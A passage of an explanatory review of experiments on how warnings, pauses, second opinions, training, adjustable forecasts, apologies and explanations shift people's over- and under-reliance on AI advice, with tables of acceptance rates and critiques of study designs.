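The words seem to have worked gradually, over several checkpoints. Among people shown the words, 48% triggered the cue at the ninth checkpoint, but only 7% did at the 15th. Among those shown the cartoon face, the figure rose from 53% to 63%, so they evidently kept choosing the drone even though the face kept appearing.

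Human-like features may be a poor choice for lowering trust. *Almost Human* (2016) reports three experiments in which people received advice from a computer, an avatar or a person, and the advice gradually became less reliable. Trust fell less when the adviser was more human-like. But Huang and Li describe a driving-simulator experiment by Beller and colleagues in which an automated car displayed a hesitant face when it was uncertain. Drivers who saw the face relied on the car less and dealt with its failures faster than drivers who didn't. Perhaps the expression was easier to interpret, or perhaps drivers were more willing to take over than Okamura and Yamada's participants were to do extra inspections.

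The drone experiment can't show that words are better than pictures in general, because the cues also differed in meaning. The balloon implied that the person had probably chosen wrongly, while the triangle could have been a warning about the storm. A fairer comparison would use a picture with the same message as the balloon, such as an arrow pointing to the manual button. Participants may also have read the balloon as a hint from the experimenters about what to do.

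For a similar reason, the experiment doesn't show that triggered warnings work better than constant ones. The constant meter and the triggered balloon also differed in content, since people had to interpret the meter's reading, whereas the balloon's message directly challenged their decision. A permanent note advising people to inspect by hand in storms might have worked just as well. Okamura and Yamada think that people who had only the meter may have seen it drop without understanding what that meant for their choices, and might have worked it out in a longer session.

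### Pauses and counterarguments

A pause is meant to make people think without telling them that they are wrong. Huang and Li describe three versions. The system can require the user to decide before seeing the AI's answer, make them wait for the answer, or let them choose whether and when to see it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested these versions in 2021 and found that they reduced over-reliance.

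Deciding before seeing the AI's answer takes the most effort, but it gives the user something to compare with that answer. It also gives the designer a record of what the user would have done alone. A wait is easier to add to an existing product, but the user may not spend it thinking about the decision. At ten seconds per decision, someone who makes 200 decisions a day would lose more than half an hour and may well resent it.

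Warnings, pauses and lower expectations don't help people who can't make the judgement themselves. For example, a ten-second wait won't help a tourist who speaks no French translate a menu.

Counterarguments give the user something to think about during the pause. An AI that has labelled a hotel review as fake might point out that the review mentions a broken lift, which probably only a guest would know about. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason try both pauses and counterarguments when users' trust is high.

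A counterargument is more specific than a disclaimer, but it is harder to use because the user has to decide which reasons are stronger. Someone who doesn't know what fake reviews look like can only go by which argument sounds better. If the AI argues against every recommendation it makes, it will also argue against the correct ones.

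## When warnings overshoot into disuse

A warning overshoots when it replaces over-reliance with under-reliance. The user accepts less bad advice but also rejects good advice they would previously have taken. A warning that doesn't indicate which advice is wrong carries this risk, because the user can only respond by being more skeptical of all of it.

Signal detection theory shows how the damage builds up. Suppose someone accepts advice whenever it seems convincing enough. Right advice usually seems more convincing than wrong advice, so they initially accept 90% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong. Each additional warning raises their threshold for accepting advice by half a standard deviation, without improving their ability to tell right advice from wrong.

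| Doses of warning | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 60% |
| One | 78% | 40% |
| Two | 61% | 23% |
| Three | 41% | 11% |

The first dose makes the user more cautious but no better at telling right advice from wrong, even though it cuts acceptance of wrong advice by 20 percentage points and acceptance of right advice by only 12. The third dose cuts acceptance of right advice by 20 points and acceptance of wrong advice by 12. The harm a warning does therefore depends partly on how cautious its readers already were.

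Doubt about one property of a system can also spread to the rest. A driver who finds that a navigation app underestimates journey times may start to ignore its directions too, even though they are no worse than before.

### Three cues tested on good and bad advice

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured how people used both kinds of advice. Their 400 participants each answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographed jars. Participants answered each question alone, saw advice from the language model GPT-4o, and then answered again. Half of the logic advice was wrong.

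A control group saw ordinary advice. The other participants saw one of three altered versions:

- The disclaimer version ended with a reminder to verify the information.
- The highlighting version shaded the words that the model had been least certain of when it generated them.
- The implicit-answer version gave the reasoning but left people to work out the answer.

The table shows how often people accepted advice that differed from their first answer. For the jars, advice is "right" if it would have improved the person's estimate. People could also move only part of the way towards the advice, so Bo and colleagues used three definitions of acceptance. A dagger marks a statistically significant difference from the control group.

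| Task and advice | Control | Disclaimer | Highlighting | Implicit answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, right | 66% | 71% | 52% | 58% |
| Logic, wrong | 56% | 44% | 38%† | 37%† |
| Jars, any movement, right | 91% | 91% | 93% | 67%† |
| Jars, any movement, wrong | 85% | 78% | 77% | 57%† |
| Jars, over halfway, right | 80% | 74% | 80% | 45% |
| Jars, over halfway, wrong | 61% | 53% | 58% | 45%† |
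| Jars, all the way, right | 47% | 39% | 30%† | 34% |
| Jars, all the way, wrong | 32% | 21%† | 23% | 33% |

On the logic questions, highlighting and the implicit answer both significantly reduced acceptance of wrong advice. They also reduced acceptance of right advice, by 14 and 8 points, but neither drop was statistically significant. This is weak evidence that people kept relying on right advice as much as before, because the experiment could reliably detect only drops of about 20 points or more. Each group received right advice only about 100 times, and some of those cases didn't count because the person already had the right answer.

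The significant losses were in the jar task. With the implicit answer, the share of people who moved at all towards better advice fell from 91% to 67%. Some of those who didn't move may have trusted the advice but not wanted to finish the arithmetic. With highlighting, people moved towards good advice as often as the control group did, but fewer adopted it completely.

At the halfway cut-off, the implicit answer reduced acceptance of right advice by 35 points, but the reported p-value of 0.17 looks wrong. A smaller drop in the same group, at the lowest cut-off, had a p-value below 0.001, so the larger drop may also have been significant.

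The disclaimer did better on the logic questions, where people accepted slightly more right advice and less wrong advice. Neither change was significant by itself, but the ratio of the two acceptance rates rose from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04), which Bo and colleagues count as an improvement in appropriate reliance. The evidence is weak, since they tested three cues on several measures and the disclaimer didn't significantly improve the same ratio for the jars. The tasks may differ because people who heed a reminder to verify can reread a logic question but can't count 856 jellybeans in a photograph.

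None of the three cues significantly changed the accuracy of people's final answers on either task. People's confidence was also a poor guide to which advice to drop. On the logic questions, it rose more after they wrongly accepted or rejected advice than after they did so correctly.

### When doubt spreads to the whole system

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when people learn that an AI's confidence is miscalibrated, in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*. Participants guessed whether a photograph showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, saw an AI's answer with a confidence score, and then made a final choice. The AI was right 70% of the time, and people working alone were right 65%. Depending on the group, the AI's confidence scores averaged 60% (underconfident), 70% (well calibrated) or 80% (overconfident).

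In the first experiment, participants had to notice any mismatch for themselves. In the second, Li and colleagues told new participants whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. They also gave feedback after each of ten practice tasks and reported the AI's overall accuracy at the end of the practice. These are the results for the overconfident AI, with 42 people in each experiment:

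| Measure | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| People who recognised the overconfidence | 26% | 74% |
| Trust in the AI's predictions (out of 7) | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| Misuse (switching to a wrong AI answer) | 41.3% | 31.6% |
| Disuse (not switching to a right AI answer) | 73.2% | 80.4% |
| Accuracy gained by using the AI | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

The fall in misuse and the rise in disuse were both significant, but the difference in accuracy gained was not. The disuse rates are probably so high because they include cases where the person had already given the AI's answer and had nothing to switch. The 7-point rise is therefore more serious than it looks, since it is a larger share of the cases in which people could have benefited from the AI.

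Someone who learns that the AI's confidence scores are ten points too high should subtract ten points. Even with that correction, the AI would still be slightly more accurate than the average participant. But people lowered their trust in its predictions as well as in its scores.

The results for the underconfident AI are the best evidence that doubt spread. People who learn that an AI is more accurate than its scores imply have a reason to trust its answers more. But average trust in its predictions was 4.4 among people who received this help, compared with 5.0 among those who didn't, and disuse did not fall significantly. The same kind of help made no significant difference to people using the well-calibrated AI, so feedback alone is unlikely to explain the lower trust. Participants seem to have trusted the whole system less because its confidence scores were unreliable, even when the scores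 were too low. This evidence is weaker because Li and colleagues compared two separate experiments instead of randomly assigning people to receive help or not.

### Second opinions

A second opinion that contradicts the AI acts as a warning about a particular piece of advice, so it could in principle be more selective than a disclaimer. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) tested this with 428 people who judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with advice from an AI that classified 15 of them correctly. Some participants also saw another worker's verdict on each review, drawn from a group that agreed with the AI about 77%, 51% or 30% of the time.

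Lu and colleagues measured over-reliance as how often the final answer matched a wrong AI verdict, because they did not ask people to decide before seeing the advice. With the workers who agreed with the AI most, over-reliance fell by 12 points and under-reliance rose by 6. Both changes were larger with workers who disagreed with the AI more often. Accuracy didn't change significantly in any group, because the AI was usually right, so even a small rise in under-reliance affected many reviews.

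These second opinions were poor warnings. The workers who agreed most with the AI contradicted 40% of its wrong verdicts and 18% of its right ones. But the AI gave three times as many right verdicts as wrong ones, so it was right in 57% of these disagreements. The workers who agreed least contradicted 73% of its wrong verdicts and 69% of its right ones, so their disagreement was almost no help in identifying its errors. These workers judged about 42% of the reviews correctly, less than the 50% expected from random guessing.

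Participants followed the AI's verdicts less often anyway, whether it was right or wrong. They also became less likely to follow its wrong verdicts when the other worker agreed with it, which suggests a more general loss of trust. Few can have weighed the conflicting opinions carefully, since the median participant finished the experiment in 176 seconds and the reviews totaled at least 5,600 words.

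A second experiment, with 516 people, presented the same opinions as coming from either another worker or another AI. The label made little difference. Under-reliance rose in all four groups that saw second opinions, and accuracy fell significantly in two. In one of those two, over-reliance did not fall significantly, so participants became less accurate without any clear benefit.

In a third experiment, participants could choose whether to ask for a second opinion. Across the full groups, under-reliance still rose significantly and over-reliance did not fall significantly, but fewer than two in five people ever asked. Lu and colleagues then looked at 31 people who had asked and whose second opinions came from the workers who agreed most with the AI, and matched them with similar people in the control group. Over-reliance was 47% among those who asked and 61% among their matches, and under-reliance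 did not differ significantly.

This result is promising but exploratory. People who chose to ask may have been more careful to begin with, and matching them on characteristics such as age and education can't rule that out. They also requested an opinion only slightly more often when the AI's verdict was wrong (51%) than when it was right (47%).

### Tutorials and lessons

Training can teach people about their own limits as well as the AI's. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) designed a tutorial for people who overestimate their own reasoning and therefore use AI too little. Participants answered two sets of six logic questions with an AI's help, and some took the tutorial between the sets. The tutorial gave them feedback on four questions, explained why any wrong answers were wrong, and showed them one of the AI's mistakes.

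After the tutorial, people who had misjudged how well they did on the first six questions assessed themselves significantly more accurately. Their reliance on the AI and their accuracy did not change significantly overall, but the results differed greatly between those who had overestimated themselves and those who had underestimated themselves.

| Measure | Overestimated themselves (50 people) | Underestimated themselves (37 people) |
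|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 24% → 36% | 68% → 45% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 71% → 48% | 28% → 70% |
| Accuracy | 46% → 51% | 73% → 55% |

After He and colleagues adjusted for testing several hypotheses, the losses among underestimators were significant but the gains among overestimators were not. The researchers suggest that the tutorial made underestimators too confident in themselves, or that seeing the AI make a mistake put them off it. Underestimators agreed with the AI about as often as before, but they rejected more of its right advice and accepted more of its wrong advice. Both explanations would fit a general drop in agreement with the AI better than this pattern.

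Luck could explain much of this pattern. People who do unusually well on six questions are likely to do worse on the next six, with or without a tutorial. High scorers were also much more likely to have underestimated themselves. Accuracy in both groups moved towards the overall average of 57%. He and colleagues compared each group with its own earlier results, not with similar people who had skipped the tutorial, so the experiment doesn't show that the tutorial harmed anyone.

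Order may matter too. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) examines a debugging exercise and recommends against showing users an AI's weaknesses first, because a bad first impression can lead them to underestimate it.

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) randomly assigned final-year school students to a control group or to read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it. The students then solved maths puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. They adopted 52.1% of the wrong suggestions. According to the University of Warwick's summary of the study, the text did not significantly reduce over-reliance but did increase under-reliance on correct advice.

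*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from a two-hour workshop for 13- to 15-year-olds. Students learned how chatbots fail, then practised judging answers and improving their questions. Two days later, they solved six science problems, each with a suggested question for the chatbot. Half of these suggestions left out essential information.

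Students who had attended the workshop used 51.5% of the poor suggestions, compared with 66.7% in the control group. They used 74.4% of the good suggestions, compared with 79.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. This looks like a selective improvement, but the workshop's effect did not differ significantly between the two kinds of suggestion. Workshop students were also not significantly better at telling good suggestions from poor ones (*d′* of 0.53, compared with 0.28 in the control group).

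The workshop may have helped more with what students did after using or rejecting a suggestion. Those who attended asked a follow-up question after 59% of the poor suggestions they had used, compared with 28% in the control group. Rejecting good help also does less damage if the user has a good alternative. When control students rejected a good suggestion, their own replacement tended to lead to a worse answer, but this did not happen with workshop students.

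Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes by timetable, and 27 students who attended the workshop missed the test, so the groups may have differed from the start. Their experiment also measured whether students accepted suggested questions rather than advice.

### Warnings that spared good answers

Even a general warning can lower trust mainly in the wrong answers if readers can recognise the errors once they look for them. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) asked 419 people to rate the accuracy of 18 chatbot answers on a five-point scale. Six answers were genuine, six contained subtle fabrications and six contained obvious ones. For about half the participants, every answer came with a warning that it might contain inaccurate information about people, places or facts.

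The warning lowered ratings of both kinds of fabricated answer but did not significantly lower ratings of genuine answers. The difference between these effects was significant, though small. The warning also led people to press "dislike" more often but did not significantly reduce how often they pressed "like" or "share".

The test material made it easier for the warning to work. The obvious fabrications included an answer that changed something white to neon green, so readers needed no special knowledge to suspect it. Two-thirds of the answers were false, a high rate for an ordinary chatbot, which gave the warning many chances to be useful. Nahar and colleagues also measured opinions rather than reliance, and a reader may lower a rating from 4 to 3 and still act on the answer. They cite an experiment by van der Meer and colleagues in which warnings about misinformation also reduced trust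 in authentic news.

Telling users where an AI is weak may be safer than telling them to be suspicious. In research by Chiang and Yin, described by He and colleagues, a short lesson taught people that an AI might perform worse on data unlike its training data. They then relied on it less for unfamiliar data. Unlike a general disclaimer, such a lesson gives users a reason to keep accepting advice on familiar cases.

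A general call for scepticism fared worse, even when the AI's advice was deteriorating over time. In two image-classification experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau, reported by the German research centre TRR 318, asking people to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse.

### Testing for overshoot

Designers can easily miss overshoot if they look only at how often people accept wrong advice. A warning that stopped everyone from using the AI would reduce over-reliance to zero. A useful test measures acceptance of right and wrong advice separately, with and without the warning, and counts only cases where the user's first answer differed from the advice.

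The test also needs plenty of correct advice. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in acceptance from 70% to 60%, a tester needs about 350 cases per group in which correct advice contradicts the user, and more if each person contributes several cases. If users are already right 80% of the time, only one in five pieces of correct advice will contradict them, so each group needs about 1,750 pieces.

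A loss that isn't statistically significant may still matter. If acceptance of correct advice falls by 5 points with a margin of error of 10, the true loss could be as large as 15. The tester should decide beforehand how large a loss would be unacceptable, then check whether the results rule out a loss that large.

A test of a warning should include situations where users ought to rely on the AI, which Okamura and Yamada's simulated storm did not. The share of wrong advice should also resemble that in ordinary use, because an unusually large share makes suspicion look more useful than it is.

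A warning can reduce acceptance of wrong advice more than acceptance of right advice without making people better judges, since greater caution can produce the same pattern. Comparing *d′* with and without the warning helps to distinguish better judgment from greater caution. The tester should also count correct final decisions, because users who reject good advice may or may not find the right answer themselves.

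## Why encouragement struggles, and what does raise reliance

People who reject AI advice that would have improved their decisions should usually rely on the AI more. Some have never tried it. Others gave up on it after seeing it make mistakes, although they make bigger mistakes themselves.

Dietvorst and colleagues demonstrated this second reaction, algorithm aversion, in five experiments. In the basic version, people forecast how well business-school applicants later did, using details such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made forecasts from the same data. Most participants first completed 15 practice cases with feedback on the model's forecasts, their own or both, while a control group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether to base a cash bonus on the model's forecasts or their own.

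The model was more accurate than people in every experiment. People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's when they forecast students' success, and 90% to 97% larger when they ranked US states by airline passengers. Of the 741 people who saw both the model and a human make forecasts, 83% saw the model do better. They still bet on it less often than people who had never seen it perform. In the first experiment, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 out of 5 in the control group and 2.49 among people who had seen only the model's forecasts. Watching a human make larger errors significantly reduced confidence in the human in only one of four experiments.

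Part of the lost confidence was justified. In the largest experiment, people guessed how many of the 50 states the model would rank exactly right, and how many they would get right themselves:

| | Model | Themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses by people who had seen neither perform | 30.4 | 16.7 |
| Guesses by people who had seen both perform | 15.8 | 8.6 |
| Actual performance | 6.0 | 2.2 |

Practice made people's expectations more accurate, and those who had seen both the model's performance and their own still expected the model to do almost twice as well as they would. But practice also made them less willing to bet on the model, so their reliance got worse.

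### When people prefer the algorithm

People sometimes show the opposite of algorithm aversion. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) describes algorithm appreciation, in which people follow advice more readily when it comes from an algorithm than when the same advice comes from a person.

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combined 163 studies with 82,078 participants to find out when people prefer AI and when they prefer humans. People tended to prefer AI when it seemed more capable than a human and the task didn't seem to call for personal treatment. MIT Sloan's examples are forecasting a product's sales and dating a painting. If either condition was missing, people tended to prefer humans. The preference for AI averaged 0.27 standard deviations, conventionally a small effect, and the preference for humans averaged 0.50, a medium one. Outside coders judged how capable AI would seem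 in each study, so their judgments may not match what participants believed.

Another meta-analysis, *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), found a small average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations among consumers, based on 440 results from 76,142 people. The effects were smaller in more realistic studies. Only about 15% of the results measured behaviour, so the average reflects attitudes more than reliance.

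People also seem more reluctant to rely on AI advice when they have to act on it. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI and What Policymakers Should Know* summarises a meta-analysis of advice from generative AI. People who had to decide whether to follow the advice preferred it to come from a human, but those who only evaluated it rated AI and human advice as equally valid. A survey that only asks people to evaluate AI advice could therefore miss the reluctance that appears when they have something to lose.

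These findings suggest that encouragement has to address why people are reluctant. A patient who worries that an AI will overlook something unusual about their case may not care that it outperforms the average doctor.

### Four explanations

Where people do distrust an AI, four things could make their trust harder to raise than to lower. The evidence for them differs:

| Explanation | State of the evidence |
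|---|---|
| Failures change trust more than successes do | Researchers have measured this directly |
| People who avoid an AI never see it succeed | An inference |
| Praise from a system is less believable than an admission of weakness | An inference |
| Professionals defend their own judgement | Experts do resist algorithms more, but the motive is an inference |

The psychologist Paul Slovic proposed in 1993 that trust builds slowly and collapses quickly, an idea known as the asymmetry principle. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, measured this over 40 trials with 75 people. In each trial, participants chose which of two pictures they had seen earlier, saw an automated aid's answer, chose again and learned whether their final choice was right. They then rated their trust in the aid. Failures changed the ratings more than successes did.

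Yang and colleagues also describe a 1992 experiment by Lee and Moray in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant for 60 trials. Participants' trust in a pump rose slightly while it worked and fell sharply after each of two faults.

People can react more strongly to an AI's failures than to its successes without being biased. Suppose someone has seen an AI get 8 out of 10 answers right and expects it to be right 80% of the time. Another right answer would raise that estimate to 82% (9 out of 11), while a wrong one would lower it to 73% (8 out of 11). One failure therefore changes a sensible estimate four times as much as one success. Because successes are four times as common, the estimate stays near 80% in the long run.

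The aid in Yang and colleagues' experiment was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group, so even unbiased participants should have reacted more to its failures than to its successes. The same failure lowered trust in the aid more when the participant's final answer was also wrong. This is better evidence of bias, because it shows that people were partly judging the aid by how the trial turned out.

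A trustworthy figure for the size of the asymmetry is harder to find. Kalluri (2026), in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, gives a ratio of about 1.5, which would mean that a failure lowers trust one and a half times as much as a success raises it. Kalluri credits the ratio to a 2021 meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues. But the table that Kalluri takes from it contains only correlations between trust and factors such as a robot's performance, and a ratio of losses to gains can't be derived from those. Kalluri also gives the number of studies in the meta-analysis as 69 in one place and 142 in another. Designers shouldn't treat 1.5 as a measured value.

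Kalluri's own simulation produced ratios between 0.07 and 0.55, meaning each failure still lowered trust more than a success raised it. But the simulated robots could also repair trust, so the losses didn't accumulate. This shows that big losses after single failures need not lead to low trust overall, though a simulation can't show how people behave.

### Avoidance, self-praise and expertise

The second explanation is that only people who use an AI see how well it performs, so over-trust would tend to correct itself with use, while under-trust would last. A driver who follows every detour a navigation app suggests soon discovers some bad ones, but a driver who ignores the app never finds out how much time it would have saved. Suppose an app is right 80% of the time and everyone who sees a mistake in their first two trips stops using it. Then 36% of users quit, having seen it fail at least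 half the time, while the rest keep using it and learn its true accuracy.

This reasoning applies only when people have to use the AI to learn how well it works. If the AI shows its advice on every case and users later learn the right answer, sceptics see the same record as everyone else. More evidence doesn't always help, though. People who watched Dietvorst and colleagues' model perform became less willing to bet on it, but they had started with very high expectations. Someone who expected the model to do badly might have found the same record reassuring, but the experiments didn't separate people by how much they trusted the model beforehand.

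A message that a system is accurate is weak evidence because bad systems can display it too. Suppose 90% of good systems and 80% of bad ones display this message. Someone who thinks a system is equally likely to be good or bad should become only 53% confident that it is good after reading it. If 10% of good systems and 30% of bad ones display a warning about a serious weakness, reading the warning should instead lower that person's confidence from 50% to 25%.

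No experiment seems to have compared encouragement and warnings directly. The closest evidence is a small chatbot study by Ding and colleagues, in which neither the standard encouragement nor the standard warning had much visible effect on trust.

The evidence about professionals is mixed. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* cites two publications that report stronger aversion among experts. Dietvorst and colleagues mention a 1986 study by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen in which people with expertise used an algorithm's forecasts less and did worse as a result.

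Dietvorst and colleagues' participants were mostly students and online workers, but they too seemed to favour their own forecasts. They bet on the model more often when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts than when it was their own, though Dietvorst and colleagues warn that this comparison is between separate experiments. They suggest that aversion to algorithms may be stronger in people the algorithm threatens to replace. In another experiment, they offered some people a bonus that was easier to earn. Those people became more confident in their own forecasts and less likely to choose the model, although their confidence in the model didn't change.

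All of this could come from ordinary overconfidence. A doctor who resists an AI's diagnosis may be protecting their status, but they may also overestimate their own accuracy or know something about the patient that the AI doesn't. Pride also can't fully explain algorithm aversion, because people who saw the model err were less willing to use it even when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts rather than their own.

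### Stated accuracy and practice

Attempts to reduce algorithm aversion have a modest effect on average. *Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) combined 32 experiments and found an average improvement of 0.23 standard deviations. Changes to the setting in which people used the algorithm had the largest average effect, at 0.55. The paper lists telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and describing the task in more objective terms among the most promising approaches. Both could also make people accept more wrong advice, since neither gives them information about the particular case.

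The simplest encouragement is to tell people how accurate the AI is. Everyone in the forecasting experiments in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) received this information, along with a description of the model as sophisticated and the work of thoughtful analysts. Between 32% and 47% chose to use the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. Because every participant received the information, the experiments can't show whether it helped, but it clearly left many people unpersuaded.

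Encouragement may struggle partly because people learned the model's average error but not their own. In a task about airline passengers, participants knew that the model's ranking of a state was off by 4.3 places on average. Those who had to choose between using the model's forecasts and making their own, and chose their own, were off by 7.7. A message with both numbers would have shown them the difference. A designer could estimate each person's average error from a short practice round, though an estimate from a few dozen cases would have a wide margin of error.

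Practice with feedback lets people make the comparison themselves, but it reduced reliance in the 2015 experiments. It might encourage people more if it included cases that they tend to get wrong and the AI gets right, since Yang and colleagues found that a success by the AI raised trust more when the participant's own first answer had been wrong. Practice on only those cases, however, would exaggerate the AI's advantage and teach people to over-trust it.

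Endorsements can also be more specific than a general accuracy figure. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) cites research by DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues in which warnings and endorsements helped people adjust an AI's forecasts for unusual cases.

### Letting users adjust the output

The largest increases in reliance came from giving people some control. In the first experiment of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst and colleagues asked 288 people to forecast 20 school students' percentile ranks on a maths test. One group chose between using the model's forecasts unchanged and using only their own. Another group had the same choice but could adjust each of the model's forecasts by up to ten percentiles. In the first group, 32% chose the model, compared with 76% in the second.

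*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with a model that forecast hourly bicycle rentals. Participants could adjust its forecasts by up to 50 bicycles. The table shows how many people chose the model in each experiment. The participant counts include some people in other conditions.

| Experiment | Participants | Fixed forecasts | Adjustable forecasts |
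|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues, test scores (laboratory) | 288 | 32% | 76% |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, airline passengers | 1,040 | 47% | 75% |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, test scores (online) | 816 | 47% | 70% |
| Bohlen and colleagues, bicycle rentals | 280 | 51% | 74% |

All four differences were statistically significant and ranged from 23 to 44 percentage points, so reliance is not generally hard to raise. For comparison, the most effective warning in Okamura and Yamada's drone experiment produced a gap of 41 points, though they measured repeated choices over a route rather than a single commitment.

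Giving people more control over the model's forecasts made little difference to how often they chose it. In the online test-score experiment, 71% chose the model when they could adjust its forecasts by up to ten percentiles, 71% when the limit was five and 68% when it was two. Few people used the full adjustment allowed. Those with a limit of ten moved the forecasts by five percentiles on average, and those with a limit of two moved them by 1.3.

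Tightly limiting how much people can adjust a forecast also prevents their worst adjustments. In the airline experiment, another group could change ten of the 20 forecasts as much as they liked. They chose the model just as often (77%), but their final forecasts were no more accurate than those of people who could use the model only without changing its forecasts. Bohlen and colleagues cite a 2024 article by Sele and Chugunova, which reports that keeping a human in the loop increased uptake but made decisions less accurate.

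Letting people adjust a model's forecasts may raise reliance because it gives them a way to handle the exceptions they expect. Dietvorst and colleagues had found that people thought algorithms were better at weighing information consistently but worse at learning from mistakes, and sometimes worse at spotting exceptions. Being able to adjust forecasts doesn't have to make people trust the model more. In the first three experiments, reliance rose even though Dietvorst and colleagues found no interesting differences between groups in their confidence in the model or their estimates of its accuracy.

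A fourth experiment, with 818 people, tested whether the effect persists with experience. Participants made ten forecasts using an assigned method, learned how well they had done, and then chose a method for ten more. People who could adjust the model's forecasts were more satisfied with the process, more tolerant of errors and more willing to keep using the model than people who had to accept the forecasts unchanged. They were also more likely to believe that the model was better than they were. This is some of the best evidence that people can keep relying on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes.

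These experiments couldn't show whether people would come to rely on the model too much, because using it was always the better choice. Just as many people might choose a bad model if they could adjust it, and with a limit of two percentiles they could barely correct it.

### Showing how the model works

Bohlen and colleagues also tested whether people would use a model more if they could see how it made its forecasts. The model added up a separate contribution from each factor, such as temperature or time of day, and half of the participants saw charts of how each factor affected the forecast. Among participants who then had to choose whether to use the model, 64% of those who had seen the charts chose it, compared with 60% of those who hadn't, which wasn't a significant difference.

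The experiment doesn't rule out a useful effect. With 180 people making the choice, the margin of error on the difference is about 14 percentage points, so the charts could have raised use by as much as 18 points or lowered it by 10. People who saw the charts also made slightly smaller errors, averaging 109 bicycles instead of 116, but again this could be chance. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed 1,289 participants to detect an effect that small reliably.

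The charts may have been easy to ignore because they explained the model in general rather than any particular forecast, and participants saw them before they knew they would have to choose whether to use the model. Bohlen and colleagues suggest letting people change the inputs and watch the forecast respond, which would be harder to ignore. Even then, people who understand the model may not know when to overrule it. People who could see the forecasts and change them freely were off by 100 bicycles on average, while the model alone was off by about 80.

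### Repairing trust after a mistake

A system that fails in front of its user can apologise, explain what went wrong or promise to do better. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) tested an apology with 30 people and a four-legged robot. The robot fetched bricks for a small wall in one task and counted the bricks left in a store in the other. After a failure, it displayed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance.

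The robot's failures reduced trust by about 20 points out of 100 in both tasks. After the apology, people regained 44% of the lost trust in the fetching task and 38% in the counting task, or roughly eight points. The experiment had no group that saw a failure without an apology, so some of the recovery might have happened anyway. Most of the recovery came from ratings of how the robot interacted and communicated. Ratings of competence recovered only partly, which seems sensible because an apology isn't evidence of skill.

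Pak and Rovira (2023), in *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies*, try to explain why the same strategy succeeds in one study and fails in another. They treat repair as a form of persuasion. A message that gives information, such as the cause of the error, can change someone's mind through its content if they have the time and motivation to think about it. A bare apology works only by making a good impression. They therefore predict that explanations have longer-lasting effects and become more effective when repeated, while apologies wear off and become less effective with each use.

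They base these predictions on general research into persuasion and haven't tested them in a new experiment. There may also be a limit to what any message can do. Kalluri cites work by Esterwood and Robert in which apologies, denials, explanations and promises all failed to restore trust fully after three violations.

Repairing trust can lead to over-trust when the cause of the failure remains. If a robot miscounts a stack of bricks because it can't see behind the front row, it will miscount the next stack too, however sincere its apology seems. An apology that restores a worker's trust makes them more likely to order the wrong number of bricks. Explaining the blind spot would let the worker keep using the robot for single rows and count deeper stacks themselves.

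### Explanations that also sell wrong answers

Language models usually give reasons for their answers without being asked. *Adjust for Trust*, by Srinivasan and Thomason, uses such reasons deliberately when a user's trust seems low. This is risky because a model can write a convincing case for a wrong answer.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) measured this with 308 people and difficult questions that had two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Participants saw answers from a fictional model called Theta, and half of those answers were wrong. Each answer came with a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. The last column assumes equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

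| What accompanied the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

People agreed with bare wrong answers more often than with bare right ones because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong. The researchers also didn't ask participants to answer before seeing the advice, so some answers would have matched it anyway.

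Explanations raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong answers by about five. This improved accuracy, but it also increased over-reliance and reduced checking. When answers had no sources, people were less likely to expect to ask a follow-up question if they saw an explanation, whether the answer was right or wrong. For right answers, 71% said they were likely to ask one without an explanation and 28% with one, compared with 65% and 28% for wrong answers.

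Sources without an explanation raised agreement with right answers by six percentage points and lowered agreement with wrong answers by ten. Participants opened a link in only about 28% of cases, but 45 of them wrote that they had gone against Theta's answer when it conflicted with a source. Adding an explanation to the sources brought agreement with wrong answers back up, from 68% to 77%.

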